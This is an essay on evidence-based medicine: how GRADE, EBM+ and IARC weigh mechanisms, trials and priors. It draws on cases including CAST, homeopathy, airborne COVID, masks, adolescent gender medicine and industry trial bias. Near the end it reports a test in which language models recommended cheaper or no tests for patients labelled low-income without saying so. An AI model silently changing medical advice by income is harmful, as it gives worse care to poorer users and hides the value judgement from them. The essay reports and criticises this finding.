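The reviewers then give the claim one of seven statuses: established, provisionally established, arguable, speculative, arguably false, provisionally ruled out or ruled out. The status depends on how confident the evidence makes them and how good that evidence is. High confidence based on high-quality evidence makes a claim established. The same confidence makes it only provisionally established if the evidence is of moderate quality, and only arguable if the quality is low.

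Clinical studies can also raise or lower the status of the mechanism. The causal claim then gets the lower of the correlation's status and the mechanism's. If trials have established a correlation but the mechanism is only arguable after reviewers have considered all the evidence, the causal claim is only arguable.

This last rule would have stopped the use of the heart drugs. Before CAST, nobody had good evidence that people who took them lived longer. Because that correlation was speculative, the claim that the drugs saved lives was speculative at best, however convincing the mechanism sounded. Parkkinen and colleagues add that the mechanism wasn't well supported either, though they concede that this is easier to see in retrospect.

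In *Can Evidential Pluralism mitigate bias and motivated reasoning?*, Jones, Trofimov and colleagues (2026) answer the main objections to Evidential Pluralism. Critics say that mechanistic studies are more prone to bias. Jones and colleagues reply that the term "mechanistic study" covers everything from randomised trials to computer models, and that reviewers can check each study for the biases of its own design. They also argue that laboratory and clinical studies tend to have different biases, so agreement between them is stronger evidence than agreement between studies of one kind.

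The objection about discretion is harder to answer. A rule such as "approve the drug after two positive trials" leaves little room for pressure or wishful thinking, while EBM+ requires a series of judgements. Jones and colleagues reply that the procedure structures those judgements and sets a stricter standard for calling a treatment effective. They may be right, but they support this with argument rather than measurement, and two of the four, Wilde and Williamson, helped to create EBM+. GRADE is also structured, and pairs of experienced reviewers still disagreed about much of it. Wilde mentions a proposal to test the competing approaches in a pilot committee and compare the results with known answers, which would be a better way to settle the matter.

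### Prior probability and homeopathy

Background knowledge about mechanisms also affects how much a positive trial should change anyone's mind. Suppose researchers test 1,000 treatments in trials with 80% power, meaning that a treatment that works has an 80% chance of a positive result. A useless treatment has a 5% chance of one.

If 500 of 1,000 treatments work, 400 of those 500 will have positive trials, and so will 25 of the 500 useless ones. About 94% of the positive results (400 of 425) are then correct. If only 10 of the 1,000 treatments work, 8 of them will have positive trials, and so will about 50 of the 990 useless ones. Only about 14% of the positive results are then correct, although the trials are just as good as before.

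The share of treatments that work is the prior probability, meaning how likely the claim was before the trial. An evidence hierarchy doesn't account for it, so two trials of the same design and size get the same rank even if one tests a close relative of a proven drug and the other tests a magic charm.

This explains much of the dispute about homeopathy. Homeopaths often dilute a substance a hundredfold thirty times in a row, which is a total factor of 10<sup>60</sup>. A litre of water contains only about 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> molecules, so the remedy almost certainly contains none of the original substance. Yet Wilde cites a meta-analysis of randomised trials in which patients on homeopathic remedies did better than patients on placebo, and on a strict reading of the hierarchy, such a meta-analysis is evidence of the highest rank.

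Unknown mechanisms are common in medicine, and not knowing one isn't enough reason to reject a trial's result. The CAST researchers wrote that they didn't know how encainide and flecainide had killed people, and nobody took this as a reason to doubt that the drugs had done so. Clarke and colleagues say that trials of homeopathy don't establish that it works because nobody has established a mechanism for it. Stated so briefly, their argument would also reject the CAST finding. A much stronger objection is that homeopathic remedies could work only if a good deal of well-tested chemistry were wrong, which makes the prior probability that they work far lower than 1%.

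A claim with a low prior can still be proved, though defenders of homeopathy can fairly complain that a low enough prior would let sceptics dismiss any trial they dislike. With the error rates above, three independent positive trials in a row would raise a probability of 1% to about 98%. A lower prior would only require more trials.

That calculation assumes that the false-positive rate is 5%. If unpublished failures and poor blinding raise it to 30%, one positive trial increases a 1% prior only to about 2.6%, and more trials with the same faults add little. The same trial would still increase a 50% prior to about 73%, so these faults matter less when the claim was already plausible.

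The dispute is about whether the positive trials shared a fault. In *The Lancet* in 2005, Aijing Shang and colleagues compared 110 trials of homeopathy with 110 matched trials of conventional medicine. Among the large trials of better quality, the odds ratio was 0.88 for homeopathy (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.19), which is compatible with no effect, and 0.58 for conventional medicine (0.39 to 0.85). Homeopaths objected that the first figure came from only eight trials. That is a reasonable complaint about precision, but a treatment with such a low prior probability of working needs much better evidence than an inconclusive result.

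### How a cancer agency combines the evidence

Nobody can ethically run a trial that exposes people to a suspected carcinogen. The World Health Organization's International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) therefore counts evidence about mechanisms when it assesses whether a substance can cause cancer. It does not assess how large the risk is at a given dose.

The rules in IARC (2019) have experts rate cancer studies in humans, cancer studies in animals and mechanistic evidence separately. For mechanisms, the experts mostly look for ten "key characteristics" of carcinogens, such as damaging genes or suppressing the immune system. Evidence from people who were actually exposed counts most, followed by evidence from human cells and then by evidence from other laboratory systems. The experts then combine the ratings. The main combinations are these:

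| Cancer in humans | Cancer in animals | Mechanistic evidence | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | Any | Any | 1: carcinogenic |
| Limited or inadequate | Sufficient | Strong, in exposed humans | 1: carcinogenic |
| Limited | Sufficient | Anything less | 2A: probably carcinogenic |
| Inadequate | Sufficient | Strong, in human cells or tissues | 2A: probably carcinogenic |
| Inadequate | Sufficient | Anything less | 2B: possibly carcinogenic |
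| Inadequate | Less than sufficient | Strong | 2B: possibly carcinogenic |
| Inadequate | Sufficient | Strong, that the animal mechanism does not operate in humans | 3: not classifiable |

Before 2019, IARC's experts formed a preliminary view from the human and animal studies and used evidence about mechanisms only to adjust it. Williamson (2019), in *Evidential Proximity, Independence, and the evaluation of carcinogenicity*, gives an example of a downward adjustment. D-limonene, a chemical in citrus peel, causes kidney tumours in male rats, but IARC lowered its class because the rats get the tumours through a process that doesn't occur in humans.

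By contrast, in November 2023 an IARC working group moved PFOA, an industrial chemical once used to make non-stick coatings, up from Group 2B to Group 1. IARC's *Perfluorooctanoic Acid (PFOA) and Perfluorooctanesulfonic Acid (PFOS)* (2025) explains why. The evidence of cancer in humans was only limited, because studies of kidney and testicular cancer gave somewhat inconsistent results. The evidence in animals was sufficient, because rats of both sexes developed tumours in one well-conducted study. The mechanistic evidence was strong in exposed people, who had weaker responses to vaccines and changes in how their genes were regulated.

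Under the rules, limited human evidence and sufficient animal evidence alone would have put PFOA in Group 2A, so the mechanistic evidence raised its classification from "probably carcinogenic" to "carcinogenic". For the related chemical PFOS, the human evidence was inadequate and the animal evidence limited, so it is in Group 2B because of the mechanistic evidence alone.

*Understanding IARC's PFOA and PFOS carcinogenicity assessments* (2024), a critical commentary, argues that the working group overstated the evidence for both chemicals. Evidence based on the ten characteristics also calls for caution more generally, because experts drew up the list by studying known human carcinogens, as *Mapping assays to the key characteristics of carcinogens to support decision-making* describes. Their method shows that carcinogens tend to have these characteristics, but not that harmless substances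 lack them. If many harmless substances also suppress the immune system a little, finding that PFOA does so is weak evidence that it causes cancer. The calculation is the same as for trials, with these harmless substances as the false positives.

Williamson found another weakness in the rules as IARC applied them in 2018. The body converts styrene, which is used to make plastics, into styrene-7,8-oxide. The experts thought that if styrene causes cancer, it does so through the oxide, which would make the oxide at least as likely to be carcinogenic as styrene. But the rules required experts to judge each substance on its own evidence, and the human and animal studies supported "probably carcinogenic" for styrene and only "possibly carcinogenic" for the oxide. Other mechanistic evidence raised the oxide to "probably" as well, so the published classes were consistent, but the rules didn't guarantee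 this.

### Mechanisms inside GRADE

GRADE uses mechanisms mainly to decide whether evidence is indirect. Under its 2011 guidance, which Parkkinen and colleagues quote, raters were not to lower certainty for differences between groups of people unless they had a compelling reason to think that the biology differed enough to change the effect substantially. They would generally lower it by two levels for evidence from animals.

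Parkkinen and colleagues think GRADE's default assumes too much, because it treats people as biologically alike until someone proves otherwise. Their counterexample is ACE inhibitors, which lower blood pressure by blocking a hormone system that starts with the enzyme renin. African Caribbean patients tend to have low renin activity, so the drugs work less well for them on average. The default is still defensible, because a panel that demanded proof of similarity for every group could hardly ever use a trial.

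The CAST researchers said they didn't know whether their result applied to other patients. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors nevertheless extended the warning about flecainide to people with quite different heart conditions, without direct data. Whether they were right depends on how flecainide kills, and in particular on whether it does so only in hearts damaged by an earlier attack, which the trial can't show.

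GRADE's rules on surrogates would have given only partial protection against the heart drugs. If a panel lowered its rating of the randomised evidence by two levels because extra beats are a poor surrogate for death, it would conclude that the drugs "may" reduce deaths. That wording is suitably cautious about a benefit, but readers would not learn from it that the drugs might more than double the death rate.

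### Airborne spread of COVID-19

Early in the pandemic, the WHO said that COVID-19 spread mainly through contaminated surfaces and droplets that fall to the ground within about a metre. On 28 March 2020 it announced on social media that the disease was "NOT airborne".

Scientists who study airborne particles disagreed, partly because of how slowly such particles fall. The WHO called particles larger than about 5 to 10 micrometres "droplets". In still air, a 5-micrometre particle takes about half an hour to fall 1.5 metres, and a 10-micrometre particle takes about eight minutes. Only much larger particles, of around 100 micrometres, land within seconds. Many of the WHO's droplets could therefore drift across a room.

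Outbreaks also suggested airborne transmission. On 10 March 2020, 61 people, one of whom had symptoms, attended a two-and-a-half-hour choir rehearsal in Skagit County, Washington. Investigators later counted 32 confirmed and 20 probable cases among the others, and two people died. So many infections are hard to explain by droplets that fall within a metre.

In July 2020, 239 scientists backed an open letter asking health authorities to recognise airborne spread of COVID-19. The WHO then accepted that it couldn't rule this out in crowded, badly ventilated rooms, but it didn't describe the risk plainly in its public advice until the spring of 2021. In the meantime, many organisations spent more effort on disinfecting surfaces than on ventilation.

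The sceptics had some evidence. COVID-19 seemed less contagious than measles, the standard example of an airborne disease, and researchers had rarely managed to grow live virus from air samples. A WHO-funded review concluded in 2021 that nobody could draw firm conclusions without live virus from such samples. Critics replied in *The Lancet* that nobody had ever grown measles or tuberculosis from room air, though doctors accept that both are airborne.

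The reviewers asked for one kind of direct proof and gave too little weight to everything else. They also applied this standard to only one side. The droplet theory was also a claim about a mechanism and had no trials behind it, but the authorities already held it. A ranking of study designs can't settle a dispute like this, because both sides relied on mechanisms and observations. Reviewers who graded each step of both theories would have had to notice that the claim about falling droplets conflicted with the measured speed at which particles fall. It is hard to say how much the evidence hierarchy contributed to the delay, since the WHO had other reasons for caution, including a shortage of protective masks for hospital staff.

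Anthropic's constitution asks Claude to stay calibrated even when that puts it at odds with official scientific bodies. In April 2020, a model following that rule would have had to decide whether the aerosol scientists had a better case than the doctors who trusted the heart drugs. Both groups argued from a mechanism, and neither had a trial. But the doctors had no data on whether fewer extra beats led to fewer deaths, while the aerosol scientists had measurements of how particles move and evidence from outbreaks among people who had shared the air of a room.

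## From certainty of evidence to recommendation

Once a panel has rated its evidence, it still has to decide what to advise. The *GRADE Handbook* (Schünemann, Brożek and colleagues, 2013) calls the separation of these two judgements GRADE's defining feature. High certainty doesn't always justify a strong recommendation. Good trials show that staying on warfarin after an unexplained blood clot in a deep vein makes another clot less likely but bleeding more likely. Patients weigh these effects differently, so a panel should recommend the drug only weakly. A strong recommendation is also sometimes justified when certainty is low. No trial has compared giving antibiotics quickly with giving them slowly in sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, yet almost any panel would strongly recommend giving them quickly.

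A strong recommendation means that most people in the patient's situation would want the treatment and only a few would not. Health services can judge doctors by whether they follow it. A weak recommendation, also called conditional, means that most people would want the treatment but many would not, so the doctor should help each patient decide. A panel can also recommend a treatment only for use in research, or make no recommendation.

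### The criteria

GRADE's evidence-to-decision framework is a form that a panel fills in to move from evidence to a recommendation. *Evidence‐to‐Decision Frameworks* (Meneses‐Echavez, Alonso‐Coello et al., 2026) lists its 12 criteria. The panel judges how serious the problem is, how large the benefits and harms are, how certain the evidence is, how patients value the outcomes, and whether the benefits outweigh the harms. It also considers the resources required, how certain the estimates of those resources are, cost effectiveness, equity, whether the people affected would accept the treatment, and whether the treatment is feasible.

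*Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, 2025) treats benefits, harms, burdens, certainty of evidence and patients' values as the primary criteria for a recommendation. Costs, equity, acceptability and feasibility are secondary, and matter most when a panel advises a health system rather than a single patient.

*GRADE Evidence to Decision (EtD) frameworks* (Alonso-Coello, Schünemann and colleagues, 2016) includes an example adapted from a WHO recommendation on bedaquiline, a new drug for drug-resistant tuberculosis. The existing treatment took 20 months or more and cured fewer than half of patients. Bedaquiline cleared the bacteria from more patients' sputum, but there were 10 more deaths per 100 patients among those who took it, with an interval from 0 to 89 more. The panel couldn't agree on whether the benefits outweighed the harms, so it voted. Ten members said yes, four said no and two abstained.

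The panel then made a conditional recommendation for bedaquiline, mainly for patients whose bacteria resisted so many drugs that doctors couldn't put together an effective treatment without it. It reasoned that other patients would be unlikely to accept a drug that might increase their risk of dying. It also promised to revise the advice by 2015 if substantial new data appeared.

The panel had recorded that clearing bacteria from sputum mattered less to patients than survival, yet it relied on that surrogate outcome to justify accepting a possible increase in deaths. The form makes this weak point in the argument easy to find, though a reader may still agree with the panel because these patients had few other options.

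Some evidence suggests that such forms help. Meneses-Echavez and colleagues describe a study of 66 guidelines in which those that used a framework scored higher on standard quality checklists. But organisations that adopt a framework may be more careful anyway, and the checklists don't measure whether patients did better. Users also complained that the frameworks took a long time to use and that acceptability was hard to tell from feasibility.

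### When weak evidence can support firm advice

A panel that is unsure about a treatment's benefits and harms can seldom be confident that one outweighs the other. GRADE therefore discourages strong recommendations based on low-certainty evidence, but allows them in five situations. MAGICapp's help page for guideline writers, *When to make strong recommendations based upon low or very low confidence*, which includes a table supplied by Guyatt, explains that a panel in these situations would have little regret if later evidence proved it wrong.

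| Situation | Strong recommendation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A treatment might save lives in a life-threatening illness, and its harms are tolerable | For the treatment | Oseltamivir for avian influenza |
| The benefit is uncertain and the harm is well established | Against the treatment | Azathioprine with prednisone for a scarring lung disease |
| Two options seem equally effective, and one is clearly safer or cheaper | For the safer or cheaper one | Antibiotics instead of radiation or stomach surgery for an early stomach lymphoma |
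| Two options are known to be equally effective, and one may be more harmful | Against the one that may be more harmful | Newer blood thinners in pregnancy |
| The treatment might do catastrophic harm | Against the treatment | Testosterone for men with prostate cancer |

The exception for life-threatening situations is the riskiest. In the mid-1980s, a panel could have used it to recommend the heart rhythm drugs that CAST later found to increase deaths, because sudden death is catastrophic and the drugs' harms seemed tolerable. Avian influenza kills up to half of those infected, whereas fewer than 4% of the CAST patients on placebo died during the trial. The exception is safer when patients will probably die without treatment, because an unforeseen harm is then less able to worsen their outcome.

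### What panels do

Panels make strong recommendations on weak evidence far more often than GRADE's guidance suggests they should. *World Health Organization recommendations are often strong based on low confidence* (2014) covers WHO guidelines from 2007 to 2012. In *World Health Organization strong recommendations based on low-quality evidence*, Alexander, Brito and colleagues checked which of these recommendations fitted one of the five situations. Yao, Ahmed and colleagues did the same for the main American cardiology and oncology societies in *Discordant and inappropriate discordant recommendations in consensus and evidence based guidelines* (2021), and Chong, Sharp and colleagues did it for Ireland's national guidelines in *Strong recommendations from low certainty evidence* (2023).

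| Guidelines | Strong recommendations | Resting on low certainty or worse | Of those, fitting a permitted situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| WHO | 289 | 160 (55%) | 25 (16%) |
| US cardiology | 715 | 232 (32%) | 26 (11%) |
| US oncology | 531 | 122 (23%) | 40 (33%) |
| Ireland | 151 | 96 (64%) | about 55 of the 78 that had any studies |

Some of the recommendations that didn't fit were good advice. Alexander and colleagues concluded that 73 of the WHO's 160 should have been conditional. In another 33, the panel had rated the evidence too low, and 29 were good practice statements, advice so sensible that nobody needs to grade the evidence for it. Yao and colleagues had no such category. They counted as unjustified, for example, a strong recommendation to calculate a patient's surgical risk before a heart valve operation and discuss it with the patient, which few people would dispute. Their totals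 of 206 unjustified recommendations in cardiology and 82 in oncology are therefore probably too high. They also judged both societies by GRADE's criteria, although neither society uses GRADE.

The Irish panels did better, partly because half their guidelines dealt with emergencies. But none of them cited any of the five situations. The researchers matched the recommendations to the situations afterwards, which is easier than deciding in advance whether an exception applies.

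The strong recommendations also mostly favoured treatment, which suggests that specialists usually recommend doing something when they aren't sure. Three of GRADE's five situations mainly justify advice against something, but by Yao and colleagues' counts, 90% of the cardiologists' strong recommendations on weak evidence favoured an intervention, as did 77% of the oncologists'. Of these cardiology recommendations, panels labelled 115 as expert consensus, and 113 of those favoured an intervention.

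In interviews reported in *A number of factors explain why WHO guideline developers make strong recommendations* (2015), WHO panel members explained why they had made strong recommendations that went beyond the evidence. Some were sure that a treatment worked even though they had rated the certainty of the evidence as low. Others mentioned politics, or worried that health ministries and doctors would ignore a conditional recommendation. That worry is reasonable, since Chong and colleagues cite a finding that countries adopt the WHO's strong recommendations more often than its conditional ones. But if panels call a recommendation strong to get it adopted, readers can no longer tell from the word how sure the panel was.

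### The parachute papers

Panels can also err in the opposite direction, by treating a lack of trials as a lack of evidence. Smith (2003) mocked this error in *Parachute use to prevent death and major trauma related to gravitational challenge*, a spoof systematic review. It found no randomised trials of parachutes and suggested that the most radical champions of evidence-based medicine volunteer for one.

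The parachute joke works against anyone who accepts only trials, but not against GRADE, which lets panels raise their ratings for very large effects. A panel could therefore rate the evidence for parachutes as high certainty without any trials.

A 2003 paper joked that no randomised trial had shown that parachutes work, and doctors have often used the joke to defend treatments that are nothing like parachutes. *A novel trial methodology to test interventions with very large effect sizes* (Powell, Olivier and Prasad, 2022) cites an analysis of 822 articles that referred to the 2003 paper. Of these, 35 compared a particular medical practice to a parachute. Researchers had tested 22 of those practices in randomised trials, and only six had positive results. Another study searched more than 80,000 comparisons in Cochrane's database and found just one treatment with a reliably large effect on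 deaths.

*Parachute use to prevent death and major trauma when jumping from aircraft* (2018) describes a trial in which people jumped from parked aircraft with either a parachute or an empty backpack. Researchers approached 92 aircraft passengers, and 23 agreed to take part. Nobody in either group died or was seriously hurt. ENTtoday, a magazine for ear, nose and throat doctors, gives the average altitude as 0.6 metres for participants and 9,146 metres for those who didn't take part.

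If people already believe that a treatment works, those who need it most will refuse to go without it, and a trial may enrol only people who have little to gain. A well-run trial can then find no effect of a treatment that saves other people's lives. It therefore makes sense to demand trials when the effect is modest or unknown and the patients who need the treatment most would agree to take part. A trial that meets neither condition may be worse than no trial, because readers may take its result as proof.

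Powell and colleagues suggest a way to handle a treatment that may work so well that it needs no randomized trial against standard treatment. The first 12 patients with a certain type of rectal cancer who took dostarlimab all went into complete remission. Powell and colleagues would give new patients either dostarlimab or one of two similar drugs, with no group on standard treatment. If relapses on a drug passed a limit set in advance, such as 10%, researchers would stop using it. If all three drugs failed, they would compare the best of them with surgery, radiation and chemotherapy. Under this plan, doctors decide in advance what to do while they are unsure and what result would make them stop.

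### Masks

In January 2023 Tom Jefferson and colleagues updated a Cochrane review of ways to slow the spread of respiratory viruses. They pooled trials, mostly in the community, that compared medical masks with no masks. For laboratory-confirmed influenza or COVID-19, the risk ratio was 1.01, with an interval from 0.72 to 1.42. They concluded with moderate certainty that wearing masks in the community "probably makes little or no difference". Many commentators reported that masks don't work, and Jefferson told an interviewer that there was no evidence they made any difference.

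In March, Cochrane's editor-in-chief, Karla Soares-Weiser, called the claim that masks don't work an "inaccurate and misleading interpretation". She said the review had examined whether promoting masks slows the spread of viruses, and the results were inconclusive. The review could not determine whether wearing a mask reduces a person's own risk.

The distinction matters because many people in the trials didn't wear the masks. In a large trial in Bangladesh, a campaign raised proper mask-wearing in villages from 13% to 42%, and symptomatic infections fell by about 9%. If a mask cut its wearer's risk by 30% and did nothing for anyone else, the same campaign would reduce infections by about 9%. Promoting masks can therefore have a small effect even if wearing one has a fairly large effect, just as being invited to have a colonoscopy prevents less cancer than having one.

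But the commentators had some basis for their reading, because Cochrane's own phrase, "probably makes little or no difference", does not mean "inconclusive". The certainty rating behind that phrase looks too generous. The confidence interval runs from a 28% reduction in infections to a 42% increase, and either would matter during a pandemic. GRADE's usual deduction for such an interval would have left the evidence at low certainty or worse. Cochrane would then have written that masks "may" make little difference, or that the effect was very uncertain.

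Neither version could have settled what people should do. Wearing a mask on a crowded train is a small burden, so someone who is vulnerable might reasonably do it on a modest chance that it helps. Requiring children to wear masks all day at school for a year is a larger burden and needs better evidence. People on both sides of the debate over mask mandates spoke as if the review had settled it.

### Gender medicine for adolescents

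The same confusion has had larger consequences in the treatment of adolescents whose sense of their gender conflicts with their sex. Some take puberty blockers, which pause puberty, and later oestrogen or testosterone. Several systematic reviews have rated the certainty of the evidence that these treatments improve mental health as low or very low. The main dispute is about what follows from those ratings.

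NHS England commissioned a review from the paediatrician Hilary Cass, who published the final report in April 2024. Reviewers at the University of York could draw no conclusions about whether puberty blockers reduce distress, and found that they may impair bone growth. For hormones, they found some evidence of better mental health in the short term. Cass argued that because nearly all adolescents who start blockers go on to hormones, blockers may set them on a path they would not otherwise have taken, rather than give them time to think as intended. The patients also included many more teenage girls than in the early studies. Cass recommended using blockers only within research, which is one of the options GRADE gives panels, and "extreme caution" about hormones before 18.

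The York reviewers rated two of 103 studies of blockers and hormones as high quality and 58 as moderate, and they used all 60. Some critics falsely claimed that Cass had thrown out 98% of the studies for not being randomised trials.

Meredithe McNamara and colleagues made a better criticism in 2024, that Cass held these treatments to a higher standard than the rest of paediatrics, where doctors often have to act on weak evidence. Withholding blockers also has permanent effects, since puberty changes the body in ways that surgery can only partly reverse. The evidence for the alternative, psychological and social support, is no better. The York reviewers found only ten studies of it in these patients and rated nine as low quality.

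The US Department of Health and Human Services went further than Cass in a May 2025 report. It rated the certainty of the evidence of benefit as very low, and argued that doctors can predict serious harms from physiology even though few studies have counted them. For example, if a child takes blockers from early puberty and goes straight on to hormones, their eggs or sperm may never mature. On this view, a doctor should not offer a treatment with an unproven benefit and a probable harm that serious, even to a patient who asks for it. This argument seems to fit two of GRADE's situations: uncertain benefit with established harm, and possible catastrophic harm.

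Critics, including the American Academy of Pediatrics, replied that the report misrepresented the medical consensus. They could also point out that President Trump's order commissioning the report had already called the treatments mutilation. The report favoured psychotherapy, although the evidence for it is also very weak. Even when doctors know that a treatment can cause infertility, they still have to judge how much a particular patient would mind and how to weigh infertility against years of distress.

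Guyatt and other researchers at McMaster reviewed the evidence for gender-affirming treatments and found it mostly of low certainty. The Society for Evidence-Based Gender Medicine, a group sceptical of the treatments, funded the work. In August 2025, the researchers responded to how people were using the reviews, writing that many accepted treatments rest on low-certainty evidence and that well-informed people often choose them wisely. They argued that low certainty is a reason for doctors and patients to decide together, and that using it to forbid the treatment was "unconscionable".

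Critics reasonably reply that deciding together works when a patient knows what they value, and a 12-year-old may not be able to judge what it would mean never to have children. GRADE also allows a strong recommendation against a treatment on weak evidence when the possible harm is catastrophic, so the low rating of the evidence doesn't by itself show that restrictions are wrong. But a legal ban goes further than even a strong recommendation, which still leaves room for the few patients who would choose otherwise.

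The certainty ratings alone can't settle whether to ban the treatment or offer it. Anyone who argues from "low certainty" to a ban must also hold that the treatment's possible harms are worse than those of waiting, and that neither the adolescents nor their parents should be allowed to decide otherwise. The case for offering it needs the premise that waiting is at least as harmful, or that the family's own judgement should prevail. People can defend any of these premises, but they need to argue for them.

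### The silent default

In each of these disputes, someone went straight from uncertainty to a recommendation without stating a default, a rule for what to do when certainty is low. Cardiology panels tended to recommend treatment unless there was a reason not to. People who cited the mask review against mandates assumed that a measure should stop unless someone could prove that it worked.

Simple arithmetic shows why no single default is right. Suppose a treatment leaves a patient better off by B if it works and worse off by C if it doesn't. Treatment is better on average if the chance p that it works satisfies pB > (1 − p)C, or p > C/(B + C). The chance must be above about 9% if the gain is ten times the loss, and above about 91% if the loss is ten times the gain. If the evidence is weak and the chance is about 40%, a patient should take the first treatment and refuse the second.

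"No treatment without proof" therefore rests on the unstated assumption that wrongly giving a treatment is much worse than missing a benefit, while "treat until someone proves it useless" rests on the opposite assumption. GRADE's five situations are an attempt to state such assumptions openly, but panels must still judge what counts as catastrophic.

### What a model should do with weak evidence

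Suppose a user asks an AI model whether a supplement will help their migraines, and the only evidence is one small positive trial. If the model says it works, the user may spend months on something useless and put off a better treatment. If the model says only that the evidence is limited and that they should ask a doctor, the user learns almost nothing and will probably do what they would have done anyway. OpenAI's 2024 ranking of answers took both harms into account, as does Anthropic's rule on calibration.

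Calibration covers only the first of GRADE's two judgements, so it isn't enough here. A user could learn from a perfectly calibrated model that the supplement has a 40% chance of helping and still not know whether to try it. A more useful answer would add that the supplement is cheap and has few known risks, so a two-month trial is reasonable for someone who doesn't mind the expense. For an operation with the same 40% chance of success and a risk of permanent nerve damage, the answer should express just as much uncertainty about the benefit but give much more cautious advice.

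A model's advice depends on values even when the model doesn't state them. Meneses-Echavez and colleagues cite a test that gave nine language models identical clinical details but varied the patient's label. The models tended to recommend advanced scans for patients labelled as high-income, and often basic tests or none for those labelled as low- or middle-income. A model might have a reason to consider cost, but it should say so and ask what the patient can afford, because a reader can't tell from the recommendation alone that income changed it.

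Developers could test whether a model separates its certainty about the evidence from its recommendation by holding the evidence fixed and varying how harmful, expensive or reversible the treatment is. The model's stated confidence in the benefit should stay the same, while its advice should change. If its stated confidence falls whenever the stakes rise, the model is presenting caution as doubt about the evidence.

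## How evidence rules are gamed

Randomised trials rank highly because they have usually been more reliable than other studies. But once regulators, panels and doctors give trials and meta-analyses the most weight, anyone who needs a favourable verdict has a reason to produce them, and studies produced for that purpose may not deserve their rank.

Companies fund an estimated 70% of clinical trials, as Oostrom notes in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (2024). Some of these trials answer no open question. Merck ran one on its painkiller Vioxx, which was already on the market, to show that it caused fewer stomach problems than naproxen. The company's chief scientist classed the trial among "small marketing studies which are intellectually redundant".

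Labelling a study "randomised" is valuable in itself and easier than randomising. *Cochrane*, an article about the organisation of that name, cites interviews with Chinese authors of supposedly randomised trials, which found that only 7% of the trials were authentic. Many authors who mislabel their studies have misunderstood what randomisation is, but they still benefit from a rule based only on the label.

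### Designing a trial to win

A company can randomise patients perfectly and still bias a trial in its own favour, because before anyone enrols it chooses the comparison drug and its dose, the type of patients and the outcome to measure.

Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) draws on 75 papers that compared company-funded studies of drugs and devices with other studies. The company-funded studies were 1.27 times as likely to report favourable results (confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable conclusions. If half of the other studies reported favourable results, about 64% of the company-funded ones would.

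The usual checks for bias didn't explain this. The reviewers found no difference in how the two groups of studies randomised patients, followed them up or selected outcomes to report, and the company-funded studies were more often properly blinded. A GRADE rater using the standard list would have found no reason to mark the company-funded studies down more than the others.

The gap could arise without bias if companies mostly test drugs that they have good reason to think will work, but that explanation is harder to believe when two companies test the same pair of drugs and each finds that its own is better. *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* reports on company-funded trials of newer antipsychotics up to early 2004. Two doctors read 30 abstracts with the drugs' names and doses masked and judged which drug had come out ahead. The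 drug they picked was the sponsor's in 27 of the 30.

The full reports suggested how this might happen. Risperidone's maker tested it at 2 to 6 mg a day, but some competitors allowed up to 12 mg. Studies from the mid-1990s had already found that doses above 8 mg caused more side effects with no more benefit. Competitors of olanzapine often capped it at 15 mg, below its most effective dose of 20 mg. In two trials, a new drug could have counted as equivalent to an older one with little more than 60% of the older drug's effect. The reviewers called their explanation speculative because they couldn't prove that any of these choices had changed a result.

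Oostrom measured this better by comparing trials that tested the same pair of drugs but had different funders. Wyeth, the maker of the antidepressant Effexor, funded 14 trials comparing it with Prozac, and Effexor did better in 12. It did better in only one of three trials funded by others. Across antidepressants and antipsychotics, a drug's advantage over the other treatments in a trial was 49% larger when its maker funded the trial.

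The design features Oostrom could measure, such as dose, trial length, and the patients' age and severity of illness, accounted for an estimated 4% of that difference, though the interval ran up to 45%. Companies may still have tilted their trials, because sponsors also tended to pick weaker competitors, and comparing trials of the same pair of drugs leaves that choice out. Most of the trials were of antidepressants. For antipsychotics alone, the sponsor's advantage was smaller and statistically inconclusive.

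One remedy is to publish the full protocol, so that readers can see what the company chose and when. In *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, 359 of 409 company-sponsored trials had a public protocol. Of those, 90% favoured the sponsor, compared with 84% of the 50 without a public protocol. These figures give no sign that publishing the protocol makes results less favourable, though highly cited trials are a skewed sample because successes attract citations. A company can also publish its protocol in advance and still compare its drug with an unfair dose of a rival. GRADE lets a panel rate the evidence down as indirect if the rival drug was given at the wrong dose, but someone on the panel has to know the right dose.

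### Publishing only the winners

A company can also run several fair trials and publish the ones it likes. Suppose it runs 20 trials of a useless drug, each with a 5% chance of a result below p = 0.05. The chance of at least one "significant" result is 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 64%. Half of such flukes would make the drug look harmful, so each trial has a 2.5% chance of making it look good, and the chance that at least one does is about 40%.

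The lucky trial itself may have no flaws, so a reader can't detect the problem by reading it more carefully. The reader has to know about the other 19 trials.

Companies seeking approval for a new drug in the US must give the regulator, the FDA, the results of all their mid- and late-stage trials, so its files show what the journals left out. In 2008, Erick Turner's group compared the FDA's files with the journal articles for 12 antidepressants. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) added newer antidepressants to the comparison.

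The FDA had judged about half of the 74 older trials positive, and nearly all of those appeared in journals as positive. Of the 37 others, only four (11%) were published with results that matched the FDA's judgment. The rest went unpublished or appeared with a more favorable result. The drugs beat placebo by 0.41 standard deviations in the journals but by 0.31 in the FDA's files, so the journals exaggerated the benefit by about a third.

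GRADE's usual check for unpublished trials, a plot of results against precision, would not have detected this. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* shows such plots for the published trials of the same 12 drugs, and none suggested larger benefits in smaller trials. Yet the apparent effect of each drug fell, by between 10% and 41%, when the FDA's results replaced the published ones.

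GRADE has a cruder rule, which is to be suspicious when the trials are small and companies paid for most of them. That rule would have done better here, because half of these trials had fewer than 150 participants and companies had run them to get their drugs approved. This is only one success, and suspicion of company funding can also count against good trials. In a randomised experiment published in 2012, Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues showed doctors descriptions of invented trials. The doctors trusted a trial less if a company had funded it, even when the trial was rigorous.

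The main countermeasure is registration. From 2005, leading medical journals refused to publish trials that researchers hadn't registered before enrolling patients, and a 2007 US law required companies to post results. Turner and colleagues examined 30 trials of four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013. All 15 positive trials were published as positive, and seven of the 15 negative ones (47%) were published as negative. The exaggeration fell from 0.10 to 0.05, and to about zero when they counted only the doses the FDA had clearly approved.

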